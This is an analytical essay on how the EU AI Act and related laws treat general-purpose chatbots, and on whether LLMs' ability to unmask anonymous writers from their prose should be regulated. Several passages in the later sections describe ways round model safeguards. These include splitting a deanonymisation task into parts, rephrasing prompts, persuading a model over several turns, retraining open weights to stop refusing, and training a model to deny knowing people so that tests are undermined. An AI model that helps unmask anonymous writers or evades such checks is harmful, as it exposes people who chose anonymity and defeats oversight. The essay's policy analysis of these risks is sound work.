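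None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl, and negotiations with the European Parliament can't start until Parliament has its own position. Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserves the safeguards for individuals' rights and automated decisions in an earlier draft. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

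## When a general-purpose model falls under a rule about purposes

Under the GDPR, the library with the old peer reviews has to consider what its visitors could do with a chatbot. The AI Act's biometric rules depend much less on a chatbot's abilities than on the purpose its provider sells it for. A general model sold for almost any purpose can still fall under these rules because of how its provider describes it or how a customer sets it up.

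### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The AI Act's definitions of remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition all describe a system "for the purpose of" doing one of those things. Article 3(12), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, ties that purpose to the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documentation. A regulator can therefore find the purpose in the provider's own materials, without guessing what the engineers intended.

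The approach comes from product-safety law, in which a manufacturer assesses a product before selling it and so has to rely on the planned use. In its May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission treats intended purpose as the only test of whether a system falls under the Act's list of high-risk uses. A company that launches a tool for finding speakers in old recordings has a high-risk system even if it never gets a customer.

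Suppose instead that a company sells a chatbot for drafting and coding that also accepts sound. The company can easily predict that some user will play it a recorded call and ask who is speaking. Under Article 3(13), this is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning a use outside the intended purpose that is likely given ordinary human behaviour. Because misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, being able to predict it does not make the chatbot high-risk.

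Misuse matters more once a system is high-risk, because its provider must then assess the risks misuse creates. The provider of a gait-search tool for finding missing people must consider that an operator might use it to follow a former girlfriend. The chatbot company has no such duty under the high-risk rules, even though its product might be just as useful to the same operator.

### A chatbot for everything

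The high-risk rules apply to AI systems, and a model on its own is not a system. A developer that adds a chat window to its model has made a general-purpose AI system, which the Act defines partly by its capability to serve many purposes. The "intended purpose" of such a system is not obvious.

Under the general part of the European Commission's draft, a system's purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or rule those uses out. This applies particularly when the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and foreseeable. A provider may therefore have a high-risk system because it said nothing about recognising people.

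A single line in the terms of service excluding a high-risk use isn't enough to keep that use out of a system's intended purpose if the provider's other material promotes it. For example, the terms might forbid identifying people while a launch video shows the assistant naming party guests from their voices. *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, warns that a provider can't rely on a description that doesn't match what its system does in practice. It is more cautious than the Commission about the main rule, writing that the purpose of a broadly marketed system "may potentially be deemed" to include high-risk uses, where the Commission writes "will be deemed".

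There is some reason for that caution. The Commission is using foreseeability, which Article 3(13) connects with misuse, to infer what a provider intended. A provider could object that Article 3(12) covers only the use it actually intends. The Commission could reply that a provider who advertises a product for every use intends every use. That reply is convincing for a chatbot sold for "any office task", since ranking job applicants is an office task and also a high-risk use. It is less convincing for recognising strangers by their walk, which few buyers would expect an office assistant to do.

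Under this test, capability does not make a system high-risk by itself, but it helps to show which high-risk uses a vague description covers. For example, a chatbot that can't process video is unlikely to have gait recognition among its purposes, even if its maker advertises it in sweeping terms.

The rule gives providers a strong reason to write exclusions and repeat them everywhere. Exclusions are easy to add and don't change what the model can do. If a company excludes speaker identification in its terms and brochure, its chatbot may no longer be high-risk under the rule, even though it can still name a speaker.

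Open-source developers have a harder problem, because their licences normally let people use the software however they like, which is hard to combine with a list of forbidden uses. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless the systems are high-risk or come under the bans or the transparency rules. On the Commission's reading, a developer that publishes an open-source chatbot and calls it suitable for everything could therefore lose the exemption. A developer that publishes only the weights avoids this problem, because it has released a model and not a system.

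### When someone else changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a company takes on the duties of a provider if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. Without this rule, exclusions would be an easy way round the Act, because customers could ignore them freely.

Ana's employer might buy a chatbot whose provider has ruled out using it to identify people, load every employee's typing template into it and instruct it to find whoever typed the rude message. The employer would then be the provider of a remote biometric identification system. Once the high-risk rules start in December 2027, it would have to manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, document how it works and register it. For an ordinary office, this is far more work than being a deployer, which mainly means following the provider's instructions and supervising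 the system.

The original provider stops being responsible for that particular system. It normally has to give the new provider the information and technical access needed to comply, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A clear exclusion therefore keeps the chatbot company's own product off the high-risk list and spares the company from having to help customers who turn that product into a high-risk system.

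It is less clear what counts as changing the purpose. Suppose a manager pastes a table of key timings into a chatbot and asks who typed the message. Under Article 3(12), the purpose depends on the provider's documents, which the manager has not changed. If every misuse changed the purpose, it would be hard to see why the Act defines misuse separately. But if only a change to the documents counted, the employer could build the whole search and avoid Article 25 by never writing anything down.

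A sensible test would be whether the arrangement is meant to last. Loading the templates, saving the instructions and telling staff to use the tool looks like giving the system a new purpose, while asking a single question seems closer to misuse. The Commission said in the draft that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may set a different test.

People acting privately are not deployers under the Act, so someone who uses a chatbot at home to recognise voices on old family tapes has no duties under it. But the European Commission says in its 2025 guidelines on banned practices that criminal activity never counts as purely personal, so a stalker who used a chatbot to pick out his victim's voice in recordings could be a deployer.

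### Safeguards against banned uses

The bans in Article 5 cover general-purpose systems as well as specialised ones. For example, an employer that uses a chatbot to infer its workers' emotions from their voices breaks the ban, regardless of whether the provider's terms allow this use or anyone could have foreseen it.

The Commission also expects providers not to sell systems that are reasonably likely to behave or be used in a banned way. It expects them to build in safeguards as far as is feasible and proportionate, and to exclude banned uses in their terms. For a chatbot that might manipulate its users, the measures include safe design, technical limits and restrictions on use, all in place before the product goes on sale.

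A provider can do less when a ban depends on the setting. The Commission gives the example of the ban on inferring emotions at work and in education. A provider often can't tell whether the person uploading a recording is a call-centre manager checking on staff or a novelist checking whether an actor sounds angry enough. It can still forbid the banned use, explain the limits in its instructions and act when it learns that a customer is breaking them. It may learn this from a complaint or from checks on its own platform, but the Commission warns against general monitoring of what customers do.

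In a footnote to the ban, the Commission goes further and interprets "AI systems to infer emotions" to include, when a provider puts a product on the market, technology that is "capable of inferring emotions". Taken alone, this would bar almost any model that accepts sound from being sold for use in offices, because such models can tell that a speaker seems annoyed. The passage on general-purpose systems suggests a milder result, in which a provider whose model has this ability must take precautions but can still legally sell it.

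A provider could dispute even this milder reading. The guidelines are not binding, and they recommend interpreting the bans narrowly because breaking them brings the highest fines. Legislators have also written a rule of this kind into the Act for only one subject, in the July 2026 amendment's ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material. That ban lists a system's "capabilities" among the features that can make a provider liable, and it took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The provider could argue that legislators would not have needed such detailed wording if the older bans already worked that way.

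The European Union's amendment also gives examples of safeguards in a recital: cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and acting on reports. A company could use most of these against voice identification. For instance, it could train a model to refuse to name a speaker but still transcribe what the speaker says.

In its guidelines, the Commission does not expect a chatbot company to take precautions against customers who ask whose voice they are hearing, because the AI Act's ban on live identification by the police covers only use. The other bans also refer to placing a system on the market, and the Commission accepts that a provider's responsibility under them comes from that reference. The company should therefore take precautions against customers who infer union membership from a voice.

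The ban on building face databases is more closely related to identification. It covers AI tools that collect facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. According to the Commission, the resulting database only has to be usable for facial recognition. This is another capability test, but it applies only to faces. The Commission excludes voice samples and collections that developers use only to train or test models without identifying anyone. Gathering millions of forum posts to train a chatbot is even further outside the ban.

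### Duties that depend on a model's capabilities

European Parliament Research summarises the Act as regulating AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. The rules on models, in Articles 51 to 55, have applied since August 2025 and do not depend on what a provider advertises.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must at least document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The summary is of some use to people who write online, since a model's ability to name them depends largely on how much of their writing was in its training data. A regular in the C++ forum could learn from it that the developer had trained on Reddit, but not whether his own comments were included.

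The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those with abilities among the most advanced. These "high-impact capabilities" are hard to measure directly, so Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). A laptop performing a trillion of these every second would need more than 300,000 years to reach the threshold.

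The presumption is convenient because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as the number of people who use it.

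The threshold of 10^25 operations is based on the computation used to train a model, which is only loosely related to the model's ability to recognise people. The classifier that Patel and colleagues trained to recognise ChatGPT users needed a tiny fraction of that computation, and it is not a general-purpose model because it can do nothing else. A model trained mostly on scientific data could exceed the threshold and still barely be able to tell one Reddit user from another.

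A provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, protect the model against theft or attack, and report serious incidents. Whether these duties cover identifying who wrote an unsigned text depends on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread widely, and the definition includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, which in the EU include privacy and data protection.

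The results from Desai and colleagues support including it, because the strongest models did far better than the weakest and are open to anyone with an account. The opposing argument is that exposure matters as well as capability, and that much simpler programs can attribute a text when they have samples from every candidate. On balance, the ability to name an author without a list of candidates seems specific to the strongest models, but the ability to choose from a short list does not.

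Most providers will look for guidance in the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. The Commission presents the code as comparable to the harmonised standards that companies use to show compliance. But European Parliament Research points out that only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of conformity, and that as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for these models.

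The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Identifying people isn't one of them. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and a provider could count unmasking anonymous writers among them. The provider initially decides whether to do so.

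If a provider lists unmasking as a systemic risk, the Code requires it to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking that risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The provider would also have to give the responsible staff enough money, information and computing power for the work. If it leaves unmasking off its list, these duties do not apply to unmasking unless the AI Office challenges the omission.

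The duty to report serious incidents might also apply. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the GDPR. If a company illegally used a model to identify thousands of anonymous reviewers, the model's provider might have to report it. However, the definition requires an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system, and a chatbot that names the reviewers correctly is not malfunctioning.

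### Three versions of one chatbot

A company might offer a chatbot that accepts text, sound and video and runs on a model well above the 10^25 threshold. The company's terms, instructions and advertising all exclude identifying people, but a user plays the chatbot the recording of the work meeting and it names the unnamed speaker. This is misuse, so the chatbot isn't a high-risk identification system. The company still has the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk, and it should take precautions against customers using the chatbot to infer emotions at work.

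Now the company changes its advertising to "Play any recording and find out who is speaking". The software is the same, but its purpose is now identification. The speaker at the meeting took no part in the identification, so the only remaining question is whether the system uses a reference database. If customers upload named voice samples for comparison, those samples are a reference database and the chatbot is high-risk. If it recognises voices only from its training, it may not be high-risk, because a model's weights may not count as a database.

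In the last version, a security firm connects the original chatbot, with its exclusions, to a store of gait templates of known pickpockets. Separate software measures how people walk on station video, and the chatbot searches the store and reports any match to a guard. This is a high-risk system whatever the chatbot company's terms allow. The security firm is its provider, because it has either built a new system or given an existing one a new purpose.

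Under the Commission's draft, if several components together influence a decision about someone, the provider must classify the combination as one system. This includes AI agents that coordinate through linked actions. The firm therefore could not rely on the argument that its software only measures strides, the templates are only files and the chatbot only writes messages. It could still use a separate program to translate the guards' finished reports without making that program high-risk.

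Having the guard check every match would not help either, since human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The firm also could not call the search a preparatory task, because the draft does not allow this for a system that gives a specific recommendation about a case.

Different authorities would supervise the two companies. Under the July amendment, the AI Office normally supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, such as the chatbot. The security firm uses another company's model, so a national authority would supervise its gait search.

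### Why prose escapes in every version

Each of these products has an equivalent for unsigned texts. In the simplest case, the scientist pastes the harsh review into a chatbot whose terms forbid identifying people. A company might instead advertise its chatbot with "Paste any text and find out who wrote it". Another might connect a chatbot to a store of signed articles by thousands of journalists, much as Zhang and Zhang did in their experiment, and sell it to companies that want to know who wrote an anonymous exposé.

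The last two have the kind of purpose that the biometric rules are about, but the Commission does not consider the words of a text to be biometric data. Software that detects falls on station video may use biometric data without having that purpose, since it can measure how people move but is not meant to identify them.

| Version of the chatbot | Used on voice or gait | Used on unsigned texts |
|---|---|---|
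| Provider excludes identifying people | Outside, because identification is not its purpose | Outside, because neither the purpose nor the data fits |
| Provider advertises identification | High-risk if it compares people with stored samples, disputed if it relies on its training | Outside, because the data does not fit |
| Another company connects it to stored samples | High-risk, with that company as provider | Outside, because the data does not fit |

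The rules that extend the Act to general-purpose systems do not change this. Under the Commission's approach, broad marketing can widen a chatbot's purpose, but it does not change the kind of data the chatbot analyses. Article 25 applies only if the new purpose is high-risk, and naming the author of a text usually isn't. The safeguards concern banned uses, and no ban covers naming an author.

If a court held that writing style is biometric data after all, the tool with the store of articles would become high-risk. The chatbot advertised for naming authors would raise the same dispute about training as the one for voices. The scientist's chatbot would still fall outside the rule, because its provider ruled out using it to identify people.

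One entry on the high-risk list covers systems that public authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people in migration, asylum and border control, and it doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission's draft includes thermal or satellite imaging that detects people crossing a border without permission, although such imaging uses no biometric data and doesn't show who they are. A system that an immigration authority bought to find out which asylum seeker wrote an unsigned forum post would therefore probably be high-risk.

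Another entry covers systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. An employer that buys software to identify who wrote anonymous comments in a staff survey might come under it, though writing a survey comment is not an obvious example of the behaviour it covers. If the same employer used the software to identify an anonymous critic who had never worked there, neither entry would apply.

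## Should the ability itself be regulated?

On the Commission's reading of the AI Act, a company can advertise a chatbot as a tool for naming the authors of unsigned texts and still stay outside the Act's biometric rules. One response would be to regulate the ability itself, in any model that has it, whatever the provider sells the model for. The strongest argument for this has four premises:

1. Biometric law exists to prevent others from recognising people without their say, from traits they can't easily change.
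2. Writing style is such a trait.
3. A model that can name authors does what a biometric system does.
4. The duty should therefore fall on whoever supplies the ability.

### What biometric law protects

When Illinois passed BIPA in 2008, legislators reasoned that people can replace a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint. They were worried about criminals using stolen biometrics to impersonate their victims. With cameras that recognise passers-by, the Commission worries instead that people who feel watched will speak and act less freely.

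Only the Commission's concern applies well to unsigned writing. No bank accepts prose style as a log-in, so a thief gains little by copying it, although a model that can imitate a Reddit user could help someone impersonate them. But a reviewer who relied on anonymity loses it when a model identifies them from their writing, much as a protester does when a camera recognises them.

The argument also has to be about automatic recognition, since an editor who recognises a colleague's unsigned review breaks no biometric law.

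### How lasting is a writing style?

In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes testing Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April 2026, on texts it could not have seen. It named her from unpublished drafts, from something she wrote in high school and from genres in which she had never published. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), 150 words were enough each time, and a Semafor writer got the same result with part of his 2019 book. The book is weak evidence because the model may have read it in training. Piper's school writing is better evidence because it suggests that something in her prose has stayed the same since she was a teenager.

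A commenter on *Claude knows who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, got less impressive results with eight texts. The model identified the commenter from four of them, but their subjects seemed to give the commenter away. It missed the other four, although they had the same rhythm as the commenter's public writing.

People can partly disguise their style by having a model rewrite their text. That doesn't defeat the argument, because the law protects faces even though people can wear masks. Disguise also works only for future texts. A review sent to a conference in 2020 is already in other people's files, and the reviewer had no reason to hide their style from a model that did not yet exist.

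The objection that models often identify people from the content of their writing, rather than its style, is harder to answer. Desai and colleagues cite a 2003 study that identified papers' authors 40–45% of the time from citations alone, without a language model. A reviewer can choose not to mention that he is a wellbeing researcher, so that clue is hardly an unchangeable trait. He can't stop being one of the few specialists who hold his view, and a review without his expertise would be useless, but using this to argue for regulation extends the argument to recognising people by what they know, which biometric law has never tried to prevent.

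Someone who cares about anonymity has no obvious reason to care which clue identified the reviewer, so the case for protecting him may be stronger without the comparison to fingerprints.

### When a model works like a biometric system

A conventional keystroke system gives the same score every time it compares the same two samples, but Claude Fable 5.2 can give different answers for the same text. When Desai and colleagues ran 1,240 Reddit comments through it five times, it gave the same answer every time for only a third of them. The changes were usually from one wrong name to another. It was right in all five runs for 25% of the comments and in only some runs for 12%.

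The model worked much more like a biometric system for writers who were very familiar to it. It named the right user in all five runs for 93% of the comments from the 39 accounts it rated most familiar, compared with 0.4% for accounts that were completely unfamiliar to it. The third premise therefore holds for some people but not for most.

The people whom general AI models can identify have mostly written a great deal in public, but that does not mean they gave up their anonymity everywhere. For example, a doctor who writes a signed newspaper column has not agreed to let her patients find her posts in a forum about alcoholism.

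### Why the supplier?

Two facts favour placing a duty on the companies that supply these models. A supplier can change its model once, whereas millions of people might ask it to identify someone, many of them for personal purposes that the GDPR doesn't cover. The person identified also usually never finds out, and so can't complain.

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, from pictures of their faces. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, the company held the feature back because it might cause legal trouble in places that require consent for using biometric data. The possibility of liability was enough to make a supplier restrict an ability that its general model already had.

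Naming authors may be harder to restrict, because the ability might come with general skill in language. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy at a related task, judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text, was closely correlated with their general ability (0.94 across 61 models). Naming people follows general skill less closely. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both told human prose from AI prose about 93% of the time, but on the 398 private reviews, Sol named the right person 9% of the time and Opus 41%. Sol did slightly better on short stories.

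This suggests that training choices matter, perhaps including the choice of texts. A developer could try removing bylines and usernames from the training text, so that the model still learns from the prose but has less chance to connect it with a person. It is unclear how much this would help, or how much it would weaken other abilities, including knowledge of authorship that the model still needs, such as who wrote *Hamlet*.

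A rule on the ability to identify people would cover almost every leading model. That is a good objection to a ban, which would take away translation and coding help in order to protect reviewers. The rule's breadth is a weak objection to a duty to test and report, since few companies make such models and the AI Act already puts duties on all providers of general-purpose models.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem for supplier duties, because someone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer never sees the questions. DeepSeek's open-weight model was rarely right in the tests, so this gap in the duties is small for now, but it will grow if open models improve as Anthropic's did between September and November.

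Attribution also has lawful uses. In 1964, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used word counts to attribute disputed *Federalist Papers* to James Madison. Police may need to know who wrote a threat, and a journalist may want to check whether a politician runs an anonymous account praising himself. Historians are easy to accommodate, since the GDPR does not protect the dead. Providers could offer police and journalists separate access after checking who they are. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes programmes of this kind for some cybersecurity and life-science work. But a police force would probably get approval more easily than a freelance journalist, although anonymous writers often have more to fear from the police.

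The argument therefore supports some duty on suppliers, but not a ban on the ability.

### Four possible rules

Legislators could change the definition of biometric data, require testing against a capability threshold before release, require providers to make models refuse to identify people, or ban the act of re-identifying people. The table applies these options to four cases.

| Case | Functional definition covering style | Capability threshold | Duty to refuse or monitor | Re-identification ban, as worded in the UK |
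|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist asks a chatbot who wrote her review | Covered | Covered indirectly, through conditions on the model | Caught if the model refuses | Covered if the name is right |
| A man at home asks a downloaded model whether his former wife wrote an unsigned post | Missed if the household exemption stays | Tested before release, no control afterwards | Missed | Probably missed |
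| A company trains its own classifier to recognise logged-out customers by their prompts | Covered | Missed | Missed | Probably missed |
| A firm matches forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles by content | Missed unless the definition includes content | Mostly missed | Partly caught | Probably missed |

### A functional definition

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the term "biometrics-based data" to the AI Act. It covered data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural signals, such as voice, gait and key strikes, whether or not the data could identify the person. The final Act does not use the term, but its definition of biometric data has much the same effect because it does not require that the data allow unique identification.

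Parliament's category addressed a gap in the law that Bisztray and colleagues had described, in which companies classify people by traits too common to identify anyone. It would have done little to protect the peer reviewer, because "signals" suggests something a sensor picks up from a body, and his text contains only words.

To cover prose, legislators would have to define the data by how they are used. The definition could include any data about how a person acts or expresses themselves, if someone uses the data automatically to identify that person. A spell-checker would not be covered because it identifies nobody. Because this test depends on use, it would put duties on the scientist and perhaps on the company running her chatbot, but not on the developer of a model she downloads. A legislator could adopt it and still reject the idea that suppliers of the ability should be responsible.

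If the definition covered data that someone *could* use this way, it would include most stored writing, for the same reason that Kindt's proposal would. It would also raise the dispute from *Zellmer* over whose ability to identify people counts. One possible limit is in recital 27a of the Council's May 2026 compromise on the GDPR reform, which refers to a controller's "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities". Truth on the Market welcomes this wording as a safeguard against purely hypothetical means. As with the library's archive of peer reviews, though, this limit would exclude fewer texts as models improve.

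Some scholars would regulate inferences about people instead of sorting data into kinds. In 2019 Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". Before drawing a high-risk inference about someone, a company would have to justify using the data, explain why the inference is relevant and show that its method is reliable. The person could challenge the result. Daniel Solove argued in 2024 that the law should focus on harm and risk, because companies can infer sensitive facts from almost any data. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), the study that matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, describes a similar shift among privacy researchers, from what models memorise to what people can infer with them.

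A rule on inferences would treat style and content alike, which suits the reviewer. A university that wanted to act on a name given with 27% confidence would have trouble showing that its method was reliable. But the right to challenge an inference helps only people who know about the inference. A more accurate model would also meet the reliability condition more easily while doing more damage to anonymity.

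### What a threshold would have to measure

A capability threshold would require a developer to test a model before release and take precautions if it identified people too accurately. The test could not be a single accuracy score, because accuracy depends on the texts used. With a 10% threshold, GPT-6.1 Sol would be judged harmless on the private reviews (9% accuracy) but not on the ICML reviews (22%).

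The texts would have to be new or private, so that the model could not have seen them with a name attached. A regulator would need a reserve of such texts from volunteers and would have to replace any that leaked. The volunteers would need to range from people with no public writing to well-known authors, because an average over all of them would not show who is at risk. A model that could name only 1% of a country's 20 million forum users could still identify 200,000 people.

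Desai and colleagues' results suggest a simple way to estimate how many people are exposed. They gave the models only a name or username and asked them to rate how familiar it was. When they compared a Reddit account that Opus 5.5 had identified with one that it had not, the identified account had the higher rating about 89% of the time. Posting activity over the previous year was a weaker predictor of identification, at 78%. A regulator could ask the same question about a large sample of names without collecting any texts, but a developer could undermine the test by training the model to deny knowing people.

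The measured ability also depends on test conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. It identified none of the Reddit accounts it rated unfamiliar until the researchers used the highest effort setting, where it identified 8%. A fair test would use long texts, maximum effort, several attempts and a list of candidates, since these are all available to a determined user. It would also have to run without refusals, because a model that declines to answer can still have the ability.

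The test would also need to count wrong identifications. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers on the recent public texts, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 3.3%. Gemini could therefore do more harm to bystanders, even though it is less able to identify people.

The share of wrong names also depends on how many of the writers can be found at all. Suppose a tool names half of the findable writers correctly and 5% of them wrongly, and also names somebody for 5% of the writers it could not possibly find. If half of 1,000 texts come from findable writers, the tool gives 250 right names and 50 wrong ones, so 83% of its names are right. If only 1% come from findable writers, it gives 5 right names and 50 wrong ones, so 9% are right. A threshold would mean very little unless it specified the share of findable writers.

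Even a good threshold would miss methods that don't rely on one model's memory. The Reddit experiment in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* used two Google models and two OpenAI models together. Testing whether each model could name an author would not measure what they could do in combination. By the study's rough extrapolation, the method would still find about 35% of people among a million candidates at 90% precision.

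### Making models refuse

Companies already have rules about identifying people, and the rules differ. Anthropic's policy forbids users to "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. It exempts journalism unless the journalism serves one of those purposes. Because the rule depends on the user's purpose, a scientist who asks a model who her reviewer is out of curiosity doesn't break this particular rule, but one who asks the same question because she plans to retaliate does.

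OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, have no specific rule on identifying anonymous writers from their prose, and neither does the AI Act. The policies ban face recognition databases without consent, real-time biometric identification in public spaces and inferring emotions at work or school, which closely resembles the Act's list of banned practices. Their general ban on compromising other people's privacy might cover identifying an anonymous reviewer.

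A policy matters less than what the model does when someone asks. Desai and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2 on 500 public reviews and 500 Reddit comments, through Claude Code and the developer interface. They used either a one-line question or their longer prompt, which asks for evidence and a best guess even when the model is unsure. The sample contained more familiar writers than usual. The table shows how many texts out of 500 the model named a writer for, with the number of correct names in brackets.

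| Texts and prompt | Claude Code | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, one-line question | 64 (47) | 294 (128) |
| Reviews, longer prompt | 184 (97) | 442 (134) |
| Reddit, one-line question | 34 (22) | 296 (157) |
| Reddit, longer prompt | 291 (145) | 480 (181) |

A duty to refuse could make a difference, since the same model gave far fewer names through Claude Code than through the developer interface. But the wording of the question also had a large effect, so users might get around such a safeguard by rephrasing. Refusals also removed a larger share of the wrong names than of the right ones. With the one-line question about reviews, 73% of the names given through Claude Code were right, compared with 44% through the developer interface, so users had more reason to believe a name they got through Claude Code.

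The reasons given in the refusals fit this pattern. Of the 443 refusals in Claude Code to the one-line question about Reddit comments, 422 mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person and 6 mentioned privacy. The risk of naming the wrong person becomes a weaker reason to refuse as models become more accurate, which is when anonymous writers most need protection. A legal duty to refuse would have to be based on the writer's choice to stay anonymous, so that it applies even when the model is confident of the writer's identity.

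Refusals also change between releases. A commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* took four turns to persuade Claude Opus 4.8 to guess who had written a text, and its first twenty guesses did not include the right name. The older Opus 4.7 had named the commenter without objecting. Opus 4.8 did recognise the commenter from another text.

Monitoring has a different weakness. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* points out that many steps of its method look like ordinary use, such as summarising a profile. In its Reddit experiment, models refused to summarise 83 users because of inappropriate content in the posts rather than the purpose of the task. The study also describes how a researcher named Li got past safeguards by splitting the task into parts, and identified 6 of 24 scientists in interviews that Anthropic had published. If models from two companies did different steps,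 neither company would see the whole task.

Closer monitoring would also mean that companies inspect more of their users' conversations, including those in which anonymous writers ask a chatbot whether a post reveals their identity.

### Banning the act

Section 171 of the United Kingdom's *Data Protection Act 2018* already makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller who de-identified them. Knowingly or recklessly processing data that someone has illegally re-identified is a separate offence. The law firm Kingsley Napley traces the re-identification offence to a recommendation by Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian for health and care, which helps explain why that offence fits redacted records better than forum posts.

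The offence fits the peer review example well. The journal de-identified the data by removing the reviewer's name before sending the review to the scientist. If a chatbot gives her the right name and she did not have the journal's consent, she may have committed the offence, whether or not writing style is biometric. The offence applies to "a person", so it seems to cover people acting at home too.

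There are defences for preventing crime, for the public interest, and for journalism or academic work that the person reasonably believes is justified. A person also has a defence if they reasonably believe that the reviewer would have agreed. Section 172 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* sets conditions for a further defence for people who test whether de-identification works.

The wording of the offence leaves two large gaps. If a whistleblower starts an unsigned blog, probably no controller de-identified her posts. The offence also requires successful re-identification, so it does not cover wrongly accusing a colleague of writing the blog.

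Article 61(3) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), which creates the European Health Data Space, closes the second gap by also banning attempts to identify people. It binds people and organisations that receive health data for research and similar purposes, and will apply to most of them from March 2029. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also withdraw the permit to use the data and exclude the user for up to five years.

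This ban is easier to enforce because a public body knows who has the data. Users apply for a permit, name the people who will have access and work in a secure computing environment. The library could set similar conditions for its old peer reviews, but nobody can do so for texts already on the open web.

A broader offence could cover any attempt, even a failed one, to identify the author of an unsigned text who chose not to be named. Read literally, it would criminalise readers who have spent years guessing who Elena Ferrante is. A more reasonable offence would cover only automated identification, and only people who publish the name or use it against the writer. The limit on use would resemble Anthropic's rule, except that a court would judge the purpose instead of a company.

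The hardest part of enforcing a ban would be detecting violations, because anonymous writers rarely learn that somebody has pasted their text into a chatbot. The chatbot's provider may have a record of it, so a ban would work much better if providers also had to keep evidence of large-scale unmasking and respond to lawful requests for it. When the model runs on someone's laptop, there is no such record, and the writer would probably find out only after their name was public.
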